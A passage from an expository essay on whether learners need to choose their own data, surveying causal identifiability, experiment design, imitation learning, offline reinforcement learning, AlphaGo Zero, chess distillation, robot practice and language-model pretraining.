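| X is on, after the biologist forces Y on | 50% | 90% | 50% |

A small experiment is enough to find the direction of control. If the biologist forces X on in 20 cells and concludes that X controls Y whenever Y is on in at least 15 of them, she will be wrong at most about 2% of the time. Statisticians call a causal fact identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would settle it. Here the direction of control is identifiable from experiments but not from observation.

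### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) describes each level as requiring more detailed information than the one before. The first level is association, such as how often Y is on in cells where X is on, written P(Y = 1 | X = 1). The second is intervention, written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that someone has set X from outside. The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

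Even experiments can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. If the biologist has established that X controls Y, Y might copy X in 90% of cells and do the opposite in the other 10%, or it might copy X in 80%, always be on in 10% and always be off in 10%. Under both accounts, Y is on in 90% of cells when X is forced on and in 10% when X is forced off, so these experiments can't distinguish them. But the accounts differ on what would have happened in cells where both genes are on if X had been off. Under the first, Y would have been off in all of those cells, while under the second it would still have been on in one out of nine.

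*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for almost every system, complete knowledge of the associations leaves some questions about interventions unanswered.

Observation can still reveal some causal directions when there are more than two variables. Suppose rain and a sprinkler wet a lawn independently of each other. On days when the lawn is wet, they are related, because if it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have been on. With three variables and no hidden causes, only one arrangement of arrows produces this pattern: rain → wet lawn ← sprinkler. But such patterns can't distinguish between the chains A → B → C and C → B → A and the fork A ← B → C, because in all three, A and C are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same B.

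According to *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), two causal graphs generally look the same to an observer if they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every place where two unlinked causes share an effect, as rain and the sprinkler do. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which observation can sort into 11 groups but no further. Only four graphs are alone in their group and can therefore be identified by observation.

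Extra assumptions can narrow down which causal graphs fit the observations. Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2014 that observations determine the whole graph if each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise, and the noise is equally large for every variable, because variation then accumulates from causes to effects. But if these assumptions are false, the learner may confidently mistake effects for causes.

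### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it would take to determine which of N variables directly cause which others. Their experimenter randomises some of the variables, which means setting each by its own chance process so that its usual causes no longer affect it. They assume no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased samples, and enough data from each experiment to detect every statistical relation.

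If the biologist randomises only gene X and gene Y responds directly, X affects Y. If Y doesn't respond, either Y affects X or there is no direct link. To find out which, she needs a second experiment in which she either randomises Y but not X, or leaves both alone and sees whether they are related. She would learn nothing about the link between them from an experiment that randomises both.

A researcher who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case to work out the causal relations among N variables. She needs far fewer if she can randomise many together. With eight genes, she can label them in binary from 000 to 111 and run three rounds, randomising the genes with a 1 in the first digit, then the second, then the third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of genes, at least one round randomises one and not the other. A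 final round in which she only observes settles the remaining doubts. This takes four rounds instead of seven, and N variables take about log₂(N) + 1. For 1,024 variables, the two methods need 1,023 and 11 rounds. If practical limits restrict how many variables she can randomise at once, the number falls in between. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised at once, it is 19.

The biologist can write out this whole schedule before seeing any results. In the search for a cut-off dose, by contrast, most of the saving came from using each answer to pick the next question. Using earlier results to choose interventions helps when few variables are linked, but Eberhardt and colleagues note that it cannot improve on the worst case, in which the learner still needs N − 1 interventions.

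### Why adapting takes a causal model

A learner that only ever has to make predictions about undisturbed cells could ignore causes altogether. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that it cannot do so if conditions change enough. They measure a system's decisions by their regret,

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | system's policy]

where U is the score for a decision. If a system has zero regret under every change in a large set, its choices almost always determine the full causal model of everything that affects the score. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ.

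The two genes illustrate the idea behind the proof. A system is told that X has been forced on in a fraction *q* of the cells and Y forced off in the rest, and it bets on whether Y is on. If X controls Y, then Y will be on in 0.9*q* of the cells, and a good bettor switches from "off" to "on" when *q* passes 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If Y controls X, then Y will be on in only 0.5*q* of the cells, and a good bettor never switches. An outsider who watches where the switch occurs can work out P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) without looking inside the system.

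Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had the same treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are at risk and can't practise first by making random decisions. To do this well, a doctor or a medical AI would have to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The theorem applies only to systems that can cope with a wide range of changes, including interventions on every variable in the environment. A system that copes with fewer kinds of change may need only part of the causal model. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, though the two researchers expect it can be extended.

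This result supports a causal version of P1, the premise that a capable learner needs data suited to what it doesn't know. A system can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, so a system trained only on undisturbed cells would have no basis for predicting how altered ones behave. But the theorem doesn't require the learner to do the altering, so it doesn't directly support P2, the premise that only the learner can supply the right data.

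### Learning to experiment by imitation

Pearl argued in 2018 that a machine learning system which only optimises some property of observed data can learn only associations, whatever the property is. The strongest counterexample comes from Google DeepMind. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment purely from records of someone else's experiments.

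One study used small artificial worlds of five variables, A to E, with new causal links each time. An expert program set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions from records of the expert's runs and never acted during training.

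In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the test worlds, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network, now acting for itself, experimented on each variable, discovered the link missing from its training data and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched simple shortcuts that might have explained its success, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations.

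A second version had ten variables, but only five mattered in any one world, and a cue marked which five. The network learned to experiment once on each marked variable and leave the others alone, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

The third task used pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The network had to pick the object that was unique in one of these properties, but it wasn't told which property determined the reward. It could first use a "magic wand" to change an object's colour, for instance, and then see whether choosing the odd-coloured object earned a reward. The network learned this strategy from the expert's records and succeeded on harder arrangements than those in training. It learned much better if it also had to predict a written explanation of each result.

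Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the object task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the property that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. In the test, the third property mattered. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably when they included both. With neither, it had some success on the two familiar properties but did not generalise to the third.

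These successes needed varied training data. The five-variable network trained on 1,277 different arrangements of links. With 428 it generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly. For Chinchilla, the researchers picked each prompt as the best of ten, and the experiments involved just three objects and three properties. The study shows that passive training can teach a general method of experimenting in worlds much simpler than a laboratory.

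### Experiments that somebody else ran

These results don't contradict the mathematics, because data that a learner receives passively can still come from interventions. A medical student who reads the report of a drug trial sees the results of an intervention without having given anyone the drug. Lampinen and colleagues point out that text on the internet includes many such records, from scientific papers to accounts of how someone fixed a faulty program. Pearl's levels classify data by how they arose, so a learner that only reads about an experiment still gets second-level data.

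To learn about causes from a record of people's actions, a learner needs the record to show what they did and why. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients and didn't write down how sick they were, the drug could look harmful even if it was helping. Records of ordinary decisions often have this problem, which randomised trials avoid.

One of the follow-up tests supports the objection that somebody still had to run the experiments. When Lampinen and colleagues stopped the network from experimenting in the new worlds, it did much worse. Watching undisturbed samples instead helped, but the network still fell far short of its earlier level. It had learned from the expert's records how to investigate a world, but it couldn't learn from them which causal links a new world contained. Similarly, reports on old drugs won't establish what a new drug does unless it resembles them closely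 enough for existing theory to predict its effects.

So learning new causal facts often requires new experiments, but that doesn't mean the learner must run or choose them. A technician could carry out the binary schedule for eight genes and hand over the results, and some researchers want to build systems that propose experiments without pursuing goals. These arrangements depend on learners making good use of experiments they did not choose, which people often fail to do.

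In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked adults to find out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine worked only when two particular objects were both in place. Of the people who ran their own tests, 69% identified the right pair, compared with 45% of yoked partners who watched the same tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. The mismatched results may well have confused them, so their low score is weak evidence about learning from a clearly labelled record.

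In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that had to work out hidden programs, grammars and equations. It did better when it chose its own queries than when it received the queries and answers from an earlier run. However, the passive version also lacked the written analysis between queries, so that analysis may explain part of the benefit. The selected queries weren't generally more useful to a statistical program that weighed every hypothesis, which suggests that they mainly suited GPT-4o's own guesses. Markant and Gureckis had found much the same in people.

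Second-hand experiments can also help with one task and hurt another. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models studied the properties of imaginary crystals and then predicted the frequency of a new one. With four variables, GPT-5-mini predicted correctly 48% of the time after choosing its own interventions and 90% after receiving a well-chosen set. But it identified the causal links less accurately from that set than from its own interventions.

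### How recent language models experiment

The crystals also show that a model can predict well without knowing the causes. GPT-5.2, given six variables and only observations, predicted the new crystal's frequency correctly in 92% of cases. Its score for recovering the causal links was 0.47, where 1 means finding every link and inventing none. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its score for the links rose to 0.80. Yang and colleagues found that models often stopped early, with about half their permitted interventions unused and a theory that contradicted their results. When GPT-5-mini had to check its theory against the evidence before answering, its accuracy on four variables rose from 48% to 60%.

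Even in simple settings, most of the models researchers have compared with people do worse. On the harder version of the machine task, 34 of the 51 adults who ran their own tests found both the objects and the rule. Of the six models Samiei and colleagues tested, only GPT-5 had a higher success rate, succeeding in 22 of 24 attempts. The other five succeeded in between one and 15 of 24. On larger graphs with little data, Deb and colleagues found that a standard statistical method scored 43% for directed links, against 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% for GPT-5.4 and 24% for random guessing. The models had to reason over raw numbers without writing code, and Deb and colleagues describe the results as a way to calibrate their test more than a judgment of the models. Claude scored slightly higher from observation alone than when it could also intervene, so being able to intervene isn't enough if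 a model uses the results poorly.

In *ACED* (October 2026), Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave models a more demanding test. Each model faced a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, whose output had dropped. It had 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls would restore the output. The researchers had assigned the controls' effects at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses did not help. To pass, a model had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

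Choosing what to test seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In a companion test that spelled out the causal question, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the simpler questions correctly in at least one set-up. In the repair task, the two GPT-6 models tried the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half their attempts included a combination and dose that worked. Models that had run a working repair recommended it 95% of the time. Memory also mattered, since each model normally saw only its latest result and its own notes. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see the full history.

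We can't tell from these models what passive training alone achieves, because their developers also trained them by reinforcement learning. But Chen and colleagues also tested a short script, and its results bear directly on P2. The script ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with output, then tested them. It found a working repair in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. It was much worse at explaining the cause, and it had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. This suggests that a fixed procedure can choose experiments about as well as the best model in the study when a system has a single fault. When there were two independent faults, the script failed, and no model succeeded more than 6% of the time.

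## Learning to act from another agent's record

Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment by copying an expert's actions, but its tasks took only a few steps. Copying gets harder as tasks get longer. A language model's wrong guess in pretraining doesn't change the next word of the text, but a program that turns a car's steering wheel too far changes what it sees next. A few such errors can take the car onto the grass, where good drivers rarely go, so recordings of good drivers show little about how to get back.

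### How small errors add up

The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Suppose the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, and the task lasts *T* steps. If errors had no aftereffects, it would make εT mistakes on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why it can do much worse. An error at any of the *T* steps can lead to situations the expert never met, and the clone may then get all the remaining steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as large as the order of

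T × ε × T = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT is 1 but εT² is 100, so the guarantee allows the clone to get every step wrong, which is too pessimistic for a task this long. A driver who has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and never gets back on, would average about 37 mistakes in 100 steps. If a second error can cancel the first, a formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives about 29. But the driver who never gets back on would average about half a mistake in ten steps, so a task ten times longer leads to about 70 times as many mistakes.

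Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner make its mistakes during training. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task itself, while the expert notes the right action for each situation the learner gets into. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The cost of its mistakes is then at most about

uTε

Here ε is the learner's error rate on its own path, and *u* is the most steps it can lose to one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If it loses only the wrong step itself, *u* is 1 and the learner can expect one mistake in 100 steps. If getting back on the road takes five steps, it can expect to lose up to five. If the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

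The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and a kart can fall off. A program that cloned a human driver didn't improve with more laps from the driver, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 new examples in each, the program's kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. There, the program's last guess was only a small part of its next input.

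A DAgger learner needs data from its own behaviour but doesn't choose them, since it goes wherever its current policy takes it. P2, the premise that only the learner can supply data that fit it well enough, is half right for DAgger. Only the learner's own attempts show which situations it will get into, but the expert has to supply the right actions.

### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a clone can often avoid the εT² penalty without any correction. Their main result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the clone's network is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly. The network must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern ones do. The clone trains with the same kind of penalty as a language model in pretraining, −log of the probability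 it gave to the expert's action. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall is then

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where *J* is the average total reward, *R* is the largest possible total, |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task matters only if it changes *R*. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a maximum of 100 points, the clone would fall at most 1.4 points short with 95% confidence, whether the task took 100 steps or 10,000.

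The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. The clone and the expert meet the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to keep that chance low. A run without a disagreement loses no reward, and a run with one loses at most *R*. This is consistent with the earlier example, because a clone with a separate 1% chance of error at each step would disagree with the expert in 63% of 100-step runs. That clone needs more demonstrations, but it may not need an expert to correct it.

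Foster and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, no method of correcting the learner as it acts can in general do better than cloning. They also tested cloning on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer tasks didn't make the clones noticeably worse. A clone that had to close brackets in the right order did do worse on longer tasks, apparently because the expert's policy became more complicated.

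The kart program probably violated one of the assumptions. It steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours, which could hardly reproduce a human's driving, and when a clone can't match its expert, the errors it can't remove may again grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which exploring helps the learner. Two possible experts behave alike in most situations, but the learner can find out which one to copy by visiting one place where neither expert ever goes. The experts' recordings therefore don't help, and neither does DAgger. A learner that deliberately visits the place solves the problem almost at once. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived.

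A game-playing clone can match an expert's choice of button exactly, but a robot's joint can turn by any amount, so a robot copying an expert will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves, if the clone's policy is smooth and has no randomness or only a simple kind. In an unstable system, such as a broom balanced on a hand, no method that only studies the expert's runs can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

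Some methods avoid this problem without requiring the learner to practise. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. In stable systems, committing to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, can also help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares worst-case error growth over *T* steps. Errors can grow like 2ᵀ for a policy that picks one action at a time, but only like (k + 1)^(T/k) for one that picks *k* at a time. Over 20 steps, with chunks of five, those figures are about a million and 1,296.

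The choice matters in practice too. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain one-step cloning succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five improved one-step methods succeeded in 9.8%. But compounding errors may not be the whole reason. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors strongly affected the best chunk length only when there were few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the best length depended more on whether the expert's actions were based only on the present situation or also on earlier events.

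### The carousel with two programs

A clone sees what the expert did but not how well it turned out. If the record also includes rewards, the learner can work out which actions were mistakes. Learning from such a record without acting is called offline reinforcement learning. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested it with a "tandem" experiment modelled on Held and Hein's kitten carousel.

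One experiment trained copies of a standard game-playing program in pairs, one active and one passive. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the program estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if it takes that action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The active copy played an Atari game, and the passive copy trained on the same experiences in the same order, using the same learning rule. The two copies differed only in the random parameters they started with.

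Across 57 games, the passive copy generally failed to learn to play well from the same data that worked for the active copy. The two copies tended to agree about the value of actions the active copy usually took, but agreed less about other actions. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. If the active copy overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a worse result than it predicted and lowers its estimate. The passive copy can't try the action, so its mistake may remain until it plays the game itself.

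In a "forked" version, the researchers trained one program and then made an identical copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, while the copy trained on the original's games. The copy was therefore already a skilled player, and its data came from the same policy it started with. In all but the easiest games, the copy's play rapidly got worse.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate partly from other estimates:

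Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is the action that looks best there. If the program overrates *a′*, the error spreads to *a*. When the researchers gave the passive copy its partner's estimates to learn from, it stopped overrating actions relative to its partner, but the performance gap shrank only slightly. In the forked version, the copy's performance collapsed even when it trained without bootstrapping, using the total rewards that followed each action. Bootstrapping seems to amplify the problem without being its main cause.

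Another possible cause was that the record contained few of the actions a good player avoids. When the active copy took more random actions, the passive copy came closer to its partner's level. Giving the passive copy a larger store of past experience also helped, but usually only by delaying the decline.

The third possible cause was function approximation, which means using a network that generalises instead of a table that stores every value separately. When a network adjusts its estimate for a common action, its estimates for rare actions change too, and the data may contain little to correct them. In simple control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. When the passive copy shared its partner's network and trained only the last layer, it played as well as its partner. The researchers concluded that the failure comes mainly from thin coverage combined with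 generalisation.

The gap between the passive copy and its partner shrank substantially when 10–20% of the copy's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. This is good evidence that data from its own behaviour matter for this kind of learner. The gap also became much smaller, and in some games closed, when the copy learned to reproduce the value its partner assigned to every action, including actions that neither had taken. The partner was then acting as a curator, providing fuller information than the record of play contained.

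The experiment's design resembles that of the kitten carousel, and in both cases the passive learner recovers readily with some practice. But unlike the kitten in the gondola, the passive program received a complete record of its partner's actions. It lacked evidence about its own mistakes, a factor the kitten experiment didn't test. The program's failure also can't be due to boredom, which may explain part of the kittens' failure.

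The kittens and the program also differ once they have learned a skill. Hein's animals that had already learned to steer by sight could still do so after losing their eye movements. The forked program lost its skill, but only because it kept training on narrow data. Engineers could have preserved the skill by stopping the training. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless something restrains it, such as a rule that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Their result shows how an ordinary program fails without such restraints, but it doesn't show that the information was missing from the record.

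### What a fixed record leaves out

Sometimes the information a learner needs is missing from the record. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many recorded attempts a learner needs when the policy that collects them must be fixed in advance. Its hardest case resembles a combination lock. Suppose there are 20 doors in a row, each with two buttons, and pressing the wrong button ends the attempt. If nobody knows the code, the best fixed policy is to press buttons at random, which reaches the last door about once in 524,000 attempts. A learner that can use what it has found goes straight to the first unsolved door and tries a button there, so it needs at most 21 attempts to get through all the doors.

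In general, the number of recorded attempts needed is on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where *A* is the number of actions, *S* the number of situations, *H* the number of steps in an attempt and ε the acceptable shortfall in reward. The number is manageable if either *S* or *H* is small. Starting from a good policy doesn't remove the problem. Even if the record comes from a nearly optimal policy, halving its remaining shortfall can take exponentially many attempts.

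Xiao and colleagues also find that the number of tests grows only polynomially if someone can place the system in any situation and try any action there, as in a simulator. In the example, testing one button at each door would reveal the whole code, and a curator could write out those 20 tests beforehand. So the learner doesn't have to choose its own data here, but someone must be able to reach the situations that matter.

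That solution can fail when there are too many situations to test individually. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considered learners that describe each situation and action by *d* features and assume that value is a weighted sum of them. He let a helper who knew every possible version of the problem, but not which one was real, pick the best fixed set of tests. He also let the learner see the exact result of each test, as if it had infinite data. In some problems, the number of tests it needed still grew roughly as (1/(1 − γ))^d, where γ is close to 1 if distant rewards matter. The decisive information lies in a region that is too small for a fixed set of tests to cover, but easy to find when earlier results guide the choice of later tests. As in the search for a cut-off dose, a curator could make those choices for the learner, since Zanette's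 proof restricts only a helper who has to choose all the tests beforehand.

Real records can also be much better than the worst case. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) recorded everything a program experienced while learning each of 60 Atari games, then trained new programs on those records alone. With recent learning methods, the new programs outperformed the fully trained original. Because the records included rewards, the new programs could learn from the original's mistakes instead of copying them.

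Ostrovski and colleagues think their passive copies did worse because they had far less data at any one time, about one million recent steps compared with 200 million in a complete record. A complete record also follows the original from clumsy early play to skilled play, so it contains many errors that a record of expert play leaves out. Xiao and colleagues caution that other successes of offline learning may be less general than they look, since nearly all the promising results they examined used data from a slightly randomised version of an already good policy. Few organisations starting on a new problem would have such data.

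### Go and chess

Go provides a clear case of a system surpassing those that learned from people. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games (DeepMind, 2017). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

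AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. For each move, its network suggested promising options and a search program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually found a better move than the network alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next round of searches stronger. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

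Part of that score came from AlphaGo Zero's better network design rather than from self-play. Silver and colleagues measured the design's effect by training four networks on the same fixed record of AlphaGo Zero's games. Two changes to the design each raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. A fairer test of self-play compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that had learned from human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

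Chess provides an apparent counterexample. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that played no games during training. The researchers used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, to evaluate the positions and legal moves in 10 million games, which produced 15 billion labelled examples, or about 1,500 per game. The network, which had up to 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. It then chose moves directly, without searching through possible continuations, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

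The chess network shows that a learner can gain a great deal of capability passively once another system has done the exploring. Memorising positions wouldn't have been enough, because chess games soon reach positions that no dataset contains. The form of the labels probably mattered too. A record of good games shows mainly good moves, and similarly thin coverage caused errors in the passive Atari programs. Stockfish's scores also covered bad moves that nobody had played, so the network had less need to learn how bad they were from its own mistakes.

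Ruoss and colleagues found, however, that although their network approximated Stockfish remarkably well, perfect distillation was "still beyond reach". Some of the gap may reflect their aim, which *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out was to distil a search-based program, not to maximise playing strength. Some of it probably comes from playing without search. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 when it played its network's top-ranked move.

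Although AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play and the chess network learned passively, both learned to predict the output of a stronger player. In each round of AlphaGo Zero's training, that player was the same network with search added, so the stronger player improved whenever the network did, whereas Stockfish stayed the same throughout the chess network's training. A learner that only predicts a fixed teacher's judgments has no obvious way to go far beyond them, though Agarwal and colleagues' Atari programs show that a learner can surpass the player it learned from if the record includes rewards.

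Whether the capability already exists therefore matters for P2. A developer may be able to match an existing program by training a new one on its outputs, but surpassing every existing program requires new data. In board games, self-play is a very effective source of that data. Exploration is also easy in Go, because the rules let a computer play millions of games in days and always determine who won.

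### Robots that practise

Each attempt by a robot takes time, and the result isn't scored automatically. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a person, a hand-written check or a trained model has to judge each attempt before a robot can learn from it. Demonstrations are easier to use, and people often record them by operating the robot remotely. The large robot policies of 2025 and 2026 are therefore typically trained first to imitate demonstrations. After this stage, they can attempt many tasks but often aren't reliable enough to use without further training.

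Until recently, practice mostly improved such policies on one task at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let a policy that had learned from demonstrations practise many tasks together, then tested it on tasks it hadn't practised. They compared three ways of using its attempts. The first trained the policy to copy its own successes. The second trained a critic, another network that estimates how well each action will turn out, and used it to pick the best of several actions the policy proposed. The third trained the policy to produce actions that the critic rated highly.

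All three methods brought some improvement on new tasks if the practice tasks were varied enough. Using a critic helped more than copying successes, and training the policy on the critic's ratings helped most. One likely reason is that a critic also learns from failed attempts, whereas copying only successes discards them. The benefit grew with the number and variety of practice tasks, and variety in the kinds of solution they required was especially important. So data from a robot's own behaviour can improve its general ability as well as its skill at the task it is practising. But the researchers chose which tasks the robot practised, and it collected a fixed number of attempts at each one before its policy changed.

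Other groups reduce real practice by having the policy practise in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot would see after each action. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies that practised in a world model did better on three of four real-robot tasks than policies that practised in a conventional software simulator. But a policy may learn to exploit errors in the world model.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) shows how much a world model's accuracy can matter. It compares two world models, one of which the researchers trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully. The policies used with the two models had the same amount of real practice.

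| Real-robot task | Success before practice | After, with standard world model | After, with more faithful world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Placing bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Each figure comes from only 25 trials, so the improvement in packing boxes, from 10 successes to 15, could easily be luck. But the more faithful model led to better results on all four tasks in the study, including stacking cups. With the standard model, practice may have made the robot worse at collecting pens.

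Some recent methods keep DAgger's main idea but replace the human expert. The system in *Learning from Failure* (2026) records where a robot's attempts go wrong and uses models trained on videos of people to construct a better action for those situations. The robot improved quickly with only 20 new attempts per round. As in DAgger, the robot has to act before its mistakes can be found, but it doesn't have to work out the corrections alone.

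A robot's policy can also learn from its own behaviour while a separate system decides how it practises. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI coding agent tries to raise a robot's success rate on a task such as inserting a pin into a hole. The agent reads earlier research, forms hypotheses, rewrites the training program and tests the resulting policy on the real robot. It then uses the videos and rewards from those attempts to decide what to change next.

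## Language models trained on collected text and on their own attempts

Robots practise slowly, and a person or a program has to judge each attempt. Language models are easier to train because people have already written trillions of words for them to learn from, and a computer can check the answers to many mathematical and programming problems in seconds. Language models are therefore the largest test so far of P1, the premise that advanced capability needs data fitted to what the learner doesn't yet know, and of P2, the premise that only the learner can supply that fit.

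### Text that nobody chose for the learner

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail. It pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. Pretraining doesn't adjust the text to the model's progress, so the model presumably trained on research papers far too difficult for it early on, and was still training on sentences it could predict almost perfectly near the end.

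By the standard of P1, this is a very wasteful way to learn. Yet before any further training, the base model could solve 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. A learner can evidently acquire broad competence from enough data, even when the data are chosen without regard to its current state.

Engineers choose the training text, but they don't base the choice on the model's progress. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a language model rate about 460,000 web pages for educational value. They trained a small program to predict those ratings and used it to cut a collection of 15 trillion tokens down to 1.3 trillion. A test model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text scored 33%. Their scores on school science questions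 were 57% and 46%.

The engineers and the rating model are curators in P2's sense, though they provide only a loose fit because the filter applies the same standard for a good page at every stage of training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare this process to an assembly line on which engineers collect the data, prepare it and decide which kind of training comes next. In their view, learning in today's models has been outsourced to human experts.

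### How much a child hears

Children learn language from under 100 million words, according to Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023), who organised the first BabyLM challenge. DeepSeek's base model was trained on very roughly 100,000 times as many. If children need so few because they choose what to attend to and ask about, the gap would be strong evidence for P2.

In the challenge, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words. On the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning models outscored some models trained on trillions of words. So a passive learner can acquire much of a language's structure from about as many words as a child encounters, and most of the text in ordinary pretraining must contribute other knowledge, such as chemistry, law and programming. Many teams also ordered the text, usually from easy to hard, and this mostly failed to improve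 their models. But the teams generally fixed the order in advance, so these results are little evidence about an order that follows the learner's own errors.

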